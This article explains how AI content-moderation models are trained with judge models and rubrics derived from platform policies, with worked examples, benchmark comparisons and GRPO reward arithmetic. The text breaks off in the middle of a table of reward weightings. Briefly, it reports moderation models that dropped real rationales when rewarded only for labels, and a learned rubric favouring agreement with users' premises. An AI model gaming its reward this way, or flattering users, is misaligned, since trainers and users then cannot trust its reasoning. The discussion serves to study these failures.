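# Training and checking AI content moderators with model judges

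## What is content moderation, and why would a judge train a model to do it?

Content moderation is the work of finding material that breaks a platform's rules and deciding what to do with it. The platform's written rules about what content it allows are called its moderation policy. A moderator, who may be a person or software, compares an item with the policy and labels it, in the simplest case as "violating" or "not violating". The platform then removes the item, shows it to fewer people or leaves it alone.

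Software has helped moderate content for many years. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), begins its history with spam filters, lists of banned words and hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. In 2017, Facebook wrote publicly about using AI against extremist material. According to EFF, the large expansion came in 2020, when the pandemic suddenly shrank the human moderation workforce while social media use rose.

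Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a recent addition to content moderation. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use advanced AI models for moderation, according to *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a notice from the Oversight Board, which examines how Meta enforces its rules. Some language models used for moderation learn partly from a second model, called a judge, which scores their answers during training. The reasons for using a judge depend on where the moderation model fits in the larger system and on what kind of task moderation is.

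### One post through the system

Suppose a woman posts a short video on TikTok with a caption quoting a slur that a stranger shouted at her. Software screens the video before anyone can watch it. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, the screening covers keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. If the software detects nothing, the video goes live. If it detects a possible violation, it removes the video when confidence is high, mostly in clear-cut matters such as nudity, and otherwise sends it to a human moderator. Most of this screening uses older techniques, and TikTok says it is only starting to use large language models.

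Say the video goes live and a viewer reports it. A person may never look at the report, because Meta lets its technology settle a reported item alone where the technology can analyse it, sometimes by taking no action. In the example in Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and separate enforcement software uses that prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. Platforms can set their enforcement software differently, so the same prediction can lead to removal on one platform and no action on another.

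If the post goes to human reviewers, it joins a queue. Software ranks the queue so that reviewers reach the most serious cases early. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* lists terrorism, suicide and fast-spreading violations among them. The reviewer should know the language and the subject. She may also receive background on a word, and Meta's *How review teams work* gives an example much like this one, a racial slur that is abuse from one person and self-empowerment from another. She can escalate a hard case to specialists. If she finds a violation, she marks which rule the post breaks, and Meta uses that mark to train its automated screening.

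Suppose she removes the video. TikTok tells users why it has removed something and lets them appeal to human moderators. In the European Union, a user can then turn to an outside dispute body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. So an outside body can reject a label that has passed through the platform's whole process. The 52% doesn't measure how often platforms err overall, because people take only some decisions to a dispute body, presumably those they think are wrong.

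TikTok's automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. When people are involved, their role varies a good deal. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research on moderation shared between people and machines and finds that "human in the loop" has considerably different meanings across academic disciplines. It identifies 14 factors that affect whether the human involvement is meaningful.

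Moderating advertisements and chatbot replies involves the same task of labelling an item according to a set of written rules. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that drafts moderation rules. The researchers tested the drafts by giving them to a fixed moderation model and measuring how well it labelled ordinary text and advertisements that combine text with images. In a chatbot service, the items are the user's messages and the chatbot's answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-step check for sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, in which small, fast models pick out the relevant content and a slower model then reviews it against detailed categories. A chatbot service has less time to moderate than a social network does, since the company may want to block an unsafe output while its model is still producing it.

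### Three kinds of automated moderator

The traditional tool is a classifier. Engineers train it to reproduce the labels that people have given to thousands of items. The training data doesn't include the rules, so, as OpenAI explains, the classifier has to infer them from what the violating examples have in common and how they differ from the rest. If most training examples with a certain slur broke the rules, the classifier will tend to flag the woman's caption too, even if the policy allows people to quote abuse directed at them. Classifiers are quick and cheap to run, but engineers have to retrain them when the rules change.

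A language model can instead receive the rules as text. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combine an instruction, the moderation policy and the content into one prompt. The prompt can also include account details, such as the biography and follower count. The model writes out its reasoning, called the rationale, and then gives a label, from which engineers can also obtain a probability. Someone can change the exception for quoted slurs by editing a paragraph of the policy. The model may still apply the edited paragraph incorrectly, because real moderation policies contain severity levels, exceptions and conditions that a general-purpose model may handle badly.

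There are variants that replace the rules with decided cases. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares instruction-driven moderation, where the model works from the written rules, with example-driven moderation. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, go further and drop the rules from the decision altogether: their system retrieves similar past cases and lets the labels of those cases vote. (The word "judge" in that title refers to precedent, and no second model scores anything.)

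The most important kind of moderator for the rest of the subject is a language model trained to apply written rules. It receives the same sort of prompt, so the rules can still be edited. OpenAI built an internal tool of this type, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its decisions matched those of human experts, and gpt-oss-safeguard is a version that anyone can download. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every item takes too much time and computing power to cover all of a platform's content. In some of its launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. This is why small classifiers screen content first.

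### How a moderation model learns

The simplest way to train a language model for moderation is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to produce similar ones. Collecting these answers is slow in moderation. Liu and colleagues report that at Meta, the staff who write the rules first label a few hundred examples. Training expert reviewers to label the same way then takes a couple of months. The reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week, but many labels need several rounds of correction, and each round adds weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold.

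In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own answers instead of copying an answer it is given. It answers the same prompt several times, and each complete answer, called a rollout, receives a score, called a reward. Training then makes answers like the better-scored ones more probable. Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for the video with the quoted slur, and five end in "violating" and three in "not violating". If the correct label is "not violating", those three receive the reward and the model becomes slightly more likely to give answers like them. These small changes add up over many posts.

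In some tasks, a fixed check can supply the score, which researchers then call a verifiable reward. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them, and a sum has a right answer. When no such check exists, a judge can score the answer against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) contains a small demonstration on 402 prompts with complicated instructions, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria. A commercial model graded the answers, and its grades served as the reward. The judging cost about $12 for 50 steps of training. That would pay for very little of a trained reviewer's time, which partly explains the appeal of judges, although experts still had to choose the criteria.

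Moderation decisions are harder to check than arithmetic but easier to check than matters of taste. A model's final label can be compared with a reference label, which trainers treat as correct and which usually comes from people. This comparison can provide a verifiable reward, and OpenAI's reward for matching experts was of this general type. But a yes-or-no label carries little information about how the model reached it. One rollout might find the slur in a video's caption, find the exception for quoted abuse and conclude that the video may stay. Another might miss the slur and reach the same conclusion. A reward based only on the label would be the same for both, but missing the slur will lead to the wrong label on the next post, where the slur is an attack.

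Liu and colleagues argue that moderation differs from programming in a basic way because it has no "safety compiler" that could audit a model's reasoning. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run, always reports certain errors, and software can often check the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument. For moderation, Liu and colleagues instead use a judge that reads the whole rationale and scores whether it follows the instructions and applies the rules correctly. They combine that score with the check on the label.

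A judge is a less reliable check than a compiler. Its score is one model's assessment of another model's reasoning, and a judge that misapplies the exception for quoted slurs will reward rationales that make the same mistake. The reference label is also less certain than the answer to a sum, because it records one person's decision and a colleague might have decided differently. Researchers therefore also measure how much human labellers agree with each other, often using kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance.

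Developers can already buy this kind of training. *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*, a service announcement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists code generation and mathematics as objective tasks for rule-based graders, and instruction following and content moderation as subjective tasks for AI judges. It reports no results for moderation, and its division into objective and subjective tasks doesn't account for labels, which can also be used to check moderation decisions.

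### What a mistake does depends on the model's job

A language model can serve a moderation system in three roles, and the same mistake has different consequences in each. When the moderation model mislabels the woman's video, the platform removes it, notifies her and lets her appeal. The harm is immediate, but someone can notice it.

A judge influences moderation by scoring the model's rationales during training, and doesn't remove content itself. If it wrongly gives high scores to rationales that treat every slur as an attack, the moderation model learns to do the same and repeats the mistake in thousands of later decisions. An appeal can restore one video, but it doesn't change how the model treats slurs.

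Models also label content to train smaller classifiers, build test sets and estimate how much violating content a platform carries. Users are not notified of these labels. A model trained on a wrong label learns the error, much as it would learn a human reviewer's mistake. Errors in a test set are harder to notice, because a moderation model that makes the same mistake as the labelling model will be marked correct.

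### Counting the errors

In the invented example below, a moderation model reads 10,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules. The base rate, the share of all content that breaks the rules, is therefore 1%. The model gives each post a probability of violation, and the platform picks a threshold above which it flags the post. The last row shows the same model at the same low threshold on a test set in which half of the posts break the rules.

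| Setting | Violating, flagged | Violating, missed | Permitted, flagged | Permitted, left up | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, base rate 1% | 80 | 20 | 40 | 9,860 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| High threshold, base rate 1% | 54 | 46 | 6 | 9,894 | 90% | 54% | 0.68 |
| Low threshold, base rate 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 4,980 | 99.5% | 80% | 0.89 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations. At the low threshold, the model flags 120 posts, 80 of which are violations, so precision is 67%. Recall is the share of violating posts that the model flags, here 80 out of 100. Accuracy, the share of all posts labeled correctly, would be of little use because a program that never flagged anything would score 99%, close to the model's 99.4%.

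F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. If 1% of posts break the rules, a program that flags every post has perfect recall but 1% precision, so its F1 is about 0.02.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. R@P90 is the recall at the threshold where precision reaches 90%, and for the imaginary model it is 54%. Liu and colleagues use this measure for much of their work. It suits a platform that removes posts automatically, because it shows what share of violations the system catches when no more than one in ten removals is wrongful.

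The last row of the table shows how much the base rate matters. The model is no better than before, but its precision rises from 67% to 99.5% because the test set contains far more violations and fewer permitted posts to flag by mistake. A score from a balanced test set can therefore overstate how well a model will perform on ordinary traffic. On randomly drawn posts, one model in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reached an F1 of just 0.14, and a low base rate is probably part of the reason.

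Figures from platforms tend to measure precision. TikTok, quoted in Social Media Today, said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct", so roughly one in 42 was not. This figure doesn't measure how many violations the software missed. To estimate recall, someone has to search among the posts that nobody flagged. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* did this for the social network Bluesky by having people label posts similar in meaning to ones the platform had already moderated. Nearly 35% of these were unsafe posts that Bluesky's system had missed. Because the sample was chosen to resemble known violations, the share among all posts would presumably be much lower.

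## How is a moderation policy turned into a rubric?

A platform writes its moderation policy to make decisions about posts, while a judge uses a rubric to grade a model's reasoning about those posts. To turn the policy into a rubric, someone has to work out which sentences in it can decide a case, how those sentences depend on each other, and what applying them correctly looks like. This is slow because moderation policies are long and full of exceptions.

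### What the rules contain

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* divides a platform's policy into three parts. Label descriptions define each kind of violation in a sentence or so. The rationale gives the principles behind the rules, such as safety or respect for others. The details set out how far each label reaches and which exceptions apply. The researchers counted the words in each part for four platforms:

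| Platform | Total | Details | Rationale | Label descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 3,156 | 1,854 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 1,993 | 2,810 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 2,668 | 423 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 1,574 | 242 |

Details make up about 81% of Meta's text and 40% of Bluesky's. They are the easiest part to turn into criteria because a reviewer can check whether a person in a photograph is bleeding, but can't check a caption directly against "respect others".

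Some rules can't be turned into a test of a single post. For *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 186 statements from the public policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They left out appeals procedures, penalties for whole accounts, and rules that depend on a user's history, then merged statements with the same meaning, which left 24.

### From paragraphs to conditions

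The first step in encoding a rule is to split it into conditions that a reader can check separately. Lu and colleagues sort these conditions into three types. Content conditions concern what the post contains, such as a slur. Context conditions concern its setting, such as an audience of children. Justification conditions concern its purpose, such as condemning abuse.

The next step is to mark how the conditions relate. One condition gates another if it must be true before the other matters. For example, a ban on hate speech applies only if the attack concerns a protected characteristic, such as religion. One condition overrides another if it reverses the usual result, as an exception for news reporting does. A condition can also shift a threshold, as when a mildly bloody image is acceptable for adults but not for children. Conditions that do none of these things to each other are independent.

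These relations largely determine the order of the checks. Gates come first, then the ban, then the exceptions to it. At Meta, Liu and colleagues build this order into the moderation model's prompt. Each numbered step covers one part of the policy, and the last step is to reach a conclusion. The model must output an answer for each step as well as the final label, so staff can see where a wrong decision began.

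Definitions still leave doubtful cases, so rule writers add examples. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed format for every policy, with a definition of the harm, a list of what violates the rule, a list of exceptions, and some borderline examples. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write policies for a model that reads them as a prompt, including how long they should be.

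The last step, choosing weights, applies only to the rubric. A weight represents how much a criterion matters to the quality of an answer, and usually nothing in the policy determines it. The earlier steps also involve judgement. When two trained experts independently classified the conditions and relations for *RuleSafe-VL*, their kappa was 0.75 for conditions and 0.76 for relations. They most often disagreed about whether a condition concerned context or justification, and whether a relation was a threshold shift or an override.

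### One rule, five criteria

Here is a short invented rule, modelled on Bluesky's ban on attacks over protected characteristics and its protection for journalism and advocacy:

*Do not attack people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or disability. This includes slurs. You may quote another person's attack to report or condemn it, as long as you do not endorse it or add an attack of your own.*

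The rule contains five conditions:

- P: the words concern a protected characteristic.
- A: the words attack someone.
- Q: the user is quoting another person.
- R: the user's purpose is to report or condemn the attack.
- E: the user endorses the attack or adds another.

P gates the rest of the rule, because an insult about someone's football team falls outside it. Q, R and the absence of E together override the ban. In logical form, a post violates the rule if

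P and A and not (Q and R and not E).

The caption on the woman's video from the previous section might read: "'Go home, [slur].' A man shouted this at me outside the station today. I'm still shaking." In that case, P, A, Q and R are true and E is false, so the exception applies and the video may stay up.

That formula determines what happens to the post, but the rubric has to grade an answer about the post, so its criteria concern the answer's reasoning. The table shows scores for two invented answers. Answer 1 reads: "The user describes a frightening experience. Nothing here attacks anyone. Not violating." Answer 2 reads: "The caption contains an ethnic slur, which the user quotes from a man who shouted it at her. Slurs break the rules however they are used. Violating."

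| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States correctly whether the post contains an attack on a protected characteristic | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| States correctly whose words they are, and points to the evidence | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Checks the user's purpose and whether she endorses or adds to the attack | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the exception priority over the ban where its conditions hold | 2 | 0 | 0 |
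| Relies on no facts or rules missing from the post and the policy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1** | **4** |

Answer 2 scores higher on the rubric, although its label is wrong, because it interprets the caption correctly before relying on an invented rule. Answer 1 misses the slur and has the right label by luck. A reward based on this rubric alone would therefore favour the wrong decision, while one based on the label alone would favour the careless reading. If the label and the rubric each count for half, Answer 1 receives 0.55 and Answer 2 0.20, and an answer that applied the exception correctly would receive 1.

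The weights affect what the model learns. A model that misses the exception loses five of the ten points here, because the third and fourth criteria both depend on it. That suits a platform whose main worry is wrongly removing victims' posts. A platform more worried about missed slurs might put more weight on the first criterion. The rubric also needs a rule for criteria that don't apply to a post. If a caption contains no attack, for example, the judge should leave out the criterion about whose attack it was and rescale the others. All of this assumes that a judge can score each criterion independently, which researchers have tested as part of wider work on how stable model-given labels are.

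### Two texts for two models

The rule goes in the moderation model's prompt and the rubric in the judge's. Once training ends, the platform can run the moderation model with only the rule and the post in its prompt. If the staff later remove the quotation exception from the rule, they also have to change the rubric before training again, or the judge will keep rewarding answers that apply the exception.

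The rubric that Liu and colleagues give their judge at Meta includes questions specific to the task. In a profile-matching task, for example, the judge checks whether the reasoning compares the two profile images correctly. The judge then gives the whole answer one score, which makes up a quarter of the total reward. Checks on the label, format and length make up the rest.

A model judge can write the criteria in place of staff. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to moderate advertisements at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The judge receives the moderation model's rationale, the reference labels and the platform's guidelines. It then writes criteria, such as whether the rationale identifies the cause of the risk, and gives each a weight and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Yang and colleagues designed the method for rules that keep changing, since nobody has to rewrite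 a rubric after each change.

With this method, policy staff have no fixed rubric to inspect or approve. The judge writes separate criteria for each answer, so two answers about the same advertisement may be graded on different criteria, and a difference in their scores may come from the criteria rather than the quality of the answers. The judge also sees the correct label before it grades the reasoning, so it may score a poor argument too highly because it reaches the right result.

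### How much of the policy does a model need?

The best test of what each part of a policy contributes is ModerationBench, the test set in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. It contains 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and images, in four groups of 1,000: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had already labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resemble those, and posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, where violations should be rare. Two of the paper's co-authors labelled every post, with an agreement of 0.81 (kappa), and a third settled disagreements.

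The researchers gave models four versions of Bluesky's policy: the label descriptions alone, the descriptions with the rationale, the descriptions with the details, and all three together. On the random posts, adding the details improved F1 for every model, by up to 25%, and roughly halved the share of posts they flagged. With only a one-sentence definition of "rude", models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the rationale helped less consistently.

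The longer text slows labelling only a little, but it costs more. Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, labelled about 61 posts with text and images per minute using the label descriptions and 49 using the full policy. For GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, the cost of labelling the whole test set rose from $17 to about $63. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it rose from $26 to $41. With Flash, the full policy was cheaper than the descriptions with details because the model did less reasoning.

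The table gives results on the random posts. "Examples" means the model received the label descriptions and a set of past decisions instead of the full rules.

| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full rules | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Full rules | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
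| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full rules | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Examples | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's rules | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's rules | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Bluesky's own system | – | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The best model's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, but the comparison depends on very few posts. The paper's figures for Bluesky also conflict. One table reports that people judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe and that Bluesky flagged 0.6%. With perfect precision, Bluesky's recall would then be about 22%, not the reported 12%. Elsewhere the paper gives 2.4% unsafe and 0.3% flagged, which fit the reported scores and imply that the researchers scored about 988 posts, 24 of them unsafe. Bluesky's system caught 3 of the 24, while Gemini caught 16 and wrongly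 flagged 13 safe posts.

Because there are so few unsafe posts, the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, from about 47% to 82% for Gemini and from 4% to 31% for Bluesky. Gemini clearly finds more violations, but how many more is uncertain. Bluesky's recall is also low partly because it chooses to act only on high scores from Hive, an outside company's image classifier, such as 0.96 for self-harm. Gemini's 13 mistakes amount to about 1.3% of the random posts. The same error rate across the 1.14 billion Bluesky posts the researchers collected from March to December 2025 would mean about 15 million wrongful flags.

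On the posts Bluesky had labelled, the four main models scored an F1 of 0.92 and Bluesky scored 0.91. On the similar posts Bluesky had missed, the models scored between 0.77 and 0.83. None of the models flagged any of the organisations' posts. So the models separate clear violations from clearly harmless posts well, and their scores drop mainly on ordinary traffic, where violations are rare.

The example-based method gave about the same F1 as the full rules for the two commercial models and a lower F1 for Gemma 4. Each prompt contained ten past decisions for each label and ten safe posts. The method worked best when the examples were typical of their label. It worked worse with the examples most similar to the post under review, and the share of safe posts that models wrongly flagged rose from 13.6% to 28.7%, often because they called these posts rude. Because of the extra posts and images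 in each prompt, Gemma 4 took about 6.5 times as long with typical examples as with the full rules, and labelling the test set with GPT-5.6 cost $2,001, or 32 times as much. The examples also include Bluesky's mistakes, since the co-authors judged that about 16% of the posts it had labelled were safe.

Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to detect unsafe prompts and chatbot replies, had an F1 of only 0.14. Giving it Bluesky's rules raised that to 0.24, but Llama 4 Scout, the general model Meta built it from, reached 0.44. Training on one fixed set of categories seems to have made Llama Guard 4 worse at following a different set. Shieldstral, another safety model, is designed to accept new rules, but it flagged 34% of the random posts and reached an F1 of 0.13.

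The reference labels and the rules are both weaker than they look. The co-authors who labeled the posts are not professional moderators, and they judged each post without the conversation around it. They first disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the 24 they finally called unsafe. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers reconstructed the details by having Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, draft rules from Hive's documentation. For the labels that Bluesky leaves to people (rude, intolerant and threat), they had only some phrases from its transparency report. The part of the policy closest to hate speech therefore had the least detail, and it also caused most of the disagreements between the annotators.

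### Models find conditions more easily than they combine them

After each decision on the posts that Bluesky had labelled, ModerationBench asked the models to quote the rules they had relied on. Gemma 4 cited only half of the policy's 177 rules. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5, another downloadable model, called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude" and Qwen the exceptions to it. The two models gave priority to different parts of the same text. Because the models quoted the rules after deciding, the quotations may not reveal what produced the decisions.

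*RuleSafe-VL* tests this ability. Its 2,166 cases pair an image with text and involve nudity, dangerous behaviour or graphic injury. Models must first identify the conditions that a case meets. In a separate task, they are given a policy statement with its list of conditions and must identify how the conditions relate. They must also detect when a case lacks the information needed for a decision, then decide it once given the audience and purpose. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for each possible answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

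| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Find which conditions a case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how conditions relate | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognise whether a case can be decided | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide once the context is known | 67.1 | 91.5 |

Lu and colleagues consider the relations the main bottleneck. Most downloadable models did much worse on relations than on conditions, although the best scores on the four tasks are close. LLaVAGuard, a safety model, scored 55.9 for finding conditions and 4.7 for relating them. A stricter measure counts a case as correct only if the model decides it correctly under every audience and purpose tested. By this measure, the best model got 35.4% of cases right, compared with 84.2% for the experts.

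The quotation exception is an override, and overrides were among the easier relations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.9 on them, while no model scored above 53.5 on threshold shifts. Like the quotation exception, 30 of the benchmark's 31 overrides use a justification to lift a ban on some content. Recognizing the justification may be the harder part, because the model has to find evidence of the user's purpose in the post.

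Spelling out the conditions and relations in the prompt did not solve the problem. It changed scores on recognising whether a case can be decided by between −3.8 and +5.5 points. Splitting a rule into conditions therefore makes a model's errors easier to locate, but may not make the model much better at applying the rule. The benchmark contains no hate-speech rules and dates from spring 2026, so newer models may do better.

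### Rules that leave no discretion

If models struggle to weigh one rule against another, rule writers can try to write rules that require less weighing. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that large platforms already do this for human reviewers. A specialist can consider a rule's purpose in a difficult case, but few posts get this kind of review. Most decisions come from frontline reviewers, who generally aren't allowed to use discretion, or from models trained to predict what those reviewers would decide. Platforms therefore write "black and white" rules so that hundreds of reviewers reach the same decision.

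CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model, depends on such rules for its training. It receives a policy and a text and outputs only a label. To stop it from relying on a general sense of what looks offensive, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on policies that contradict each other. The woman's caption would violate a policy that bans every slur but would be acceptable under one that allows quoting them. The model can get both cases right only by reading the policy. For each subject, the team wrote one moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they added further variants with small changes, such as removing one group from the list of those protected.

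This training works only if each policy gives one clear answer for each text. A method called binocular labelling serves to clarify the policies and produce the labels at the same time:

1. A person writes a policy, and a language model rewords it without changing its meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same texts under both versions.
3. People review only the texts whose two labels differ, and choose the label that better fits the original policy.
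4. They rewrite the unclear passages and repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

A label that changes with the wording suggests an ambiguity, and the method finds such cases without anyone reading thousands of texts. But it misses errors that SafetyKit makes under both versions, because nobody reviews the labels that match. The team defines a clear policy as one that independent human readers agree on, but the stopping test measures whether SafetyKit gives the same labels under both versions.

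On the team's own hate-speech test, CoPE reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. The two tied at 0.84 on a public hate-speech test. CoPE's lead on the team's test is weaker evidence than the public result because that test's labels came from the same process as the training data. CoPE's F1 for harassment was only 0.73, and the team tested it only in English. CoPE also gives no rationale for its decisions, so a judge would have no reasoning to grade.

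Chakrabarti and colleagues also excluded criteria that require a reader to infer the user's intentions. The quotation exception contains such a criterion, because the user must be quoting *in order to* report or condemn. A version that doesn't depend on intent might require quotation marks and a statement that someone else said the words. Reviewers would apply that version more consistently, but it would allow abuse presented as an invented quotation, and it would prohibit a victim's report if the quotation marks were missing.

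### Rubrics found by optimisation

The methods so far begin with written rules. Another approach is to begin with decisions and search for a rubric that reproduces them. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that does this for reward models. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer, but it gives a score without reasons. ARGO looks for a readable rubric that leads a judge to the same preferences as the reward model.

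One model writes candidate rubrics. A judge applies each rubric to pairs of answers, and the rubric scores well if the judge's preferences match those of the reward model. Reinforcement learning then makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the successful ones. Formally, ARGO searches for the rubric that minimises the average of

KL(p_reward model, p_judge),

where each p is the probability of preferring the first answer of a pair, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

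Sodhi and colleagues applied this method to chatbot answers and web pages, not to moderation. The rubric for a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences valued concrete answers highly "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and favoured answers that accepted the user's premise. When the reward model was trained on the preferences of people who knew OpenAI's policies better, the rubric put more weight on accuracy and following instructions. Policy staff would probably not write down a preference for agreeing with the user, but a model trained on the resulting scores could still learn it.

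The form of the rubrics also changed during training. Early ones had many gates and caps, such as a limit on the total score if an answer helped someone cause harm. The researchers describe these mechanisms as easy to misapply. Later rubrics dropped most of them and left the judge to combine the criteria, and they matched the reward model better. A moderation rubric has to keep the policy's exceptions, but its scoring could still be simple. For example, the judge could check whether the answer applied an exception correctly instead of working through a chain of caps and deductions.

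A moderation rubric written by policy staff follows the rules but may not match how reviewers actually decide, while one found by optimisation follows reviewers' decisions, including the bad ones. If reviewers routinely removed quoted slurs despite the policy's exception for them, the search would favour a criterion that treats every slur as a violation, and the rubric would closely match their decisions. The platform could not defend those removals under its policy, but it could use the rubric to discover that its reviewers were ignoring the exception. It is less clear whether the platform could then correct the criterion by hand and get a better moderation model, because Sodhi and colleagues have not established how reliably such edits change the behaviour of a model trained on the edited rubric.

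## How does a judge's score train a moderation model, and what does it gain?

A judge uses a rubric to score each answer, and training turns many such scores into small changes in how likely the moderation model is to produce each kind of answer. Liu and colleagues give the fullest public account of how a company does this. They trained Alibaba's Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on three moderation tasks from Meta's products. They number the tasks instead of naming them, so readers can compare the training methods but can't tell how difficult or harmful the content was.

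### Four scores for one answer

Once the model has written its rationale and label, four scores make up its reward:

- The accuracy score depends on whether the label matches the reference label.
- The format score depends on whether the rationale and the answer have the required structure.
- The length score depends on whether the output falls within a target range.
- The rubric score is the judge's mark for the rationale.

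Fixed checks supply the first three, so only the rubric score needs a judge. Each score counts for a quarter:

R = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.25 × format + 0.25 × length + 0.25 × rubric

Liu and colleagues include the length score because models rewarded only for correct labels soon stopped writing real rationales. They also give rare labels extra weight, so that a model can't do well by always answering "not violating". OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, a guide for developers, warns of the same problem and recommends either balancing the data or giving rare cases more weight.

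### Comparing answers to the same post

A total of 0.65 means little by itself, because almost any answer to an easy post may earn 0.9, while a good answer to a hard one may earn 0.5. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, therefore compares each answer only with other answers to the same post. (In this name, "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training and has nothing to do with the platform's rules.) The model writes a group of rollouts for the post, and each rollout receives an advantage:

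A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change a rollout's probability. GRPO can include a penalty for drifting from the original model, but Liu and colleagues set it to zero because their models did better without it.

The caption on the woman's video quotes a slur to report abuse, so the correct label is "not violating". Suppose the model writes four rollouts. Two work through the rule step by step, and two give a one-line reason.

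| Rollout | Accuracy | Format | Length | Rubric | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, right label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | +1.4 |
| One-line reason, right label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.2 |
| Full reasoning, wrong label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.2 |
| One-line reason, wrong label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.4 |

The mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.25. The format score has no effect here, because all four rollouts have the right format and subtracting the mean removes whatever they share. The largest changes are ones a platform would want. But training also makes the one-line answer with the right label less likely and the full answer with the wrong label more likely, though these two changes are a seventh as strong as the others.

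GRPO also discards the detail in the judge's assessment, because it applies one advantage to the whole text of a rollout. If the third answer correctly recognises the quotation but then misreads the user's purpose, training reinforces both passages. The model can learn to treat them differently only from many other rollouts in which one appears without the other.

### How much should the label count?

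In the example, the wrong answer's length score exactly cancels the right answer's accuracy score, so the judge's preference for the longer rationale decides the order. Small changes in how the scores are combined reverse it:

| How the scores are combined | One-line reason, right label | Full reasoning, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal weights | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Accuracy 0.4, the others 0.2 each | +0.2 | −0.2 |
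| No length score, three equal weights | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Accuracy multiplied by rubric | −0.2 | −0.8 |

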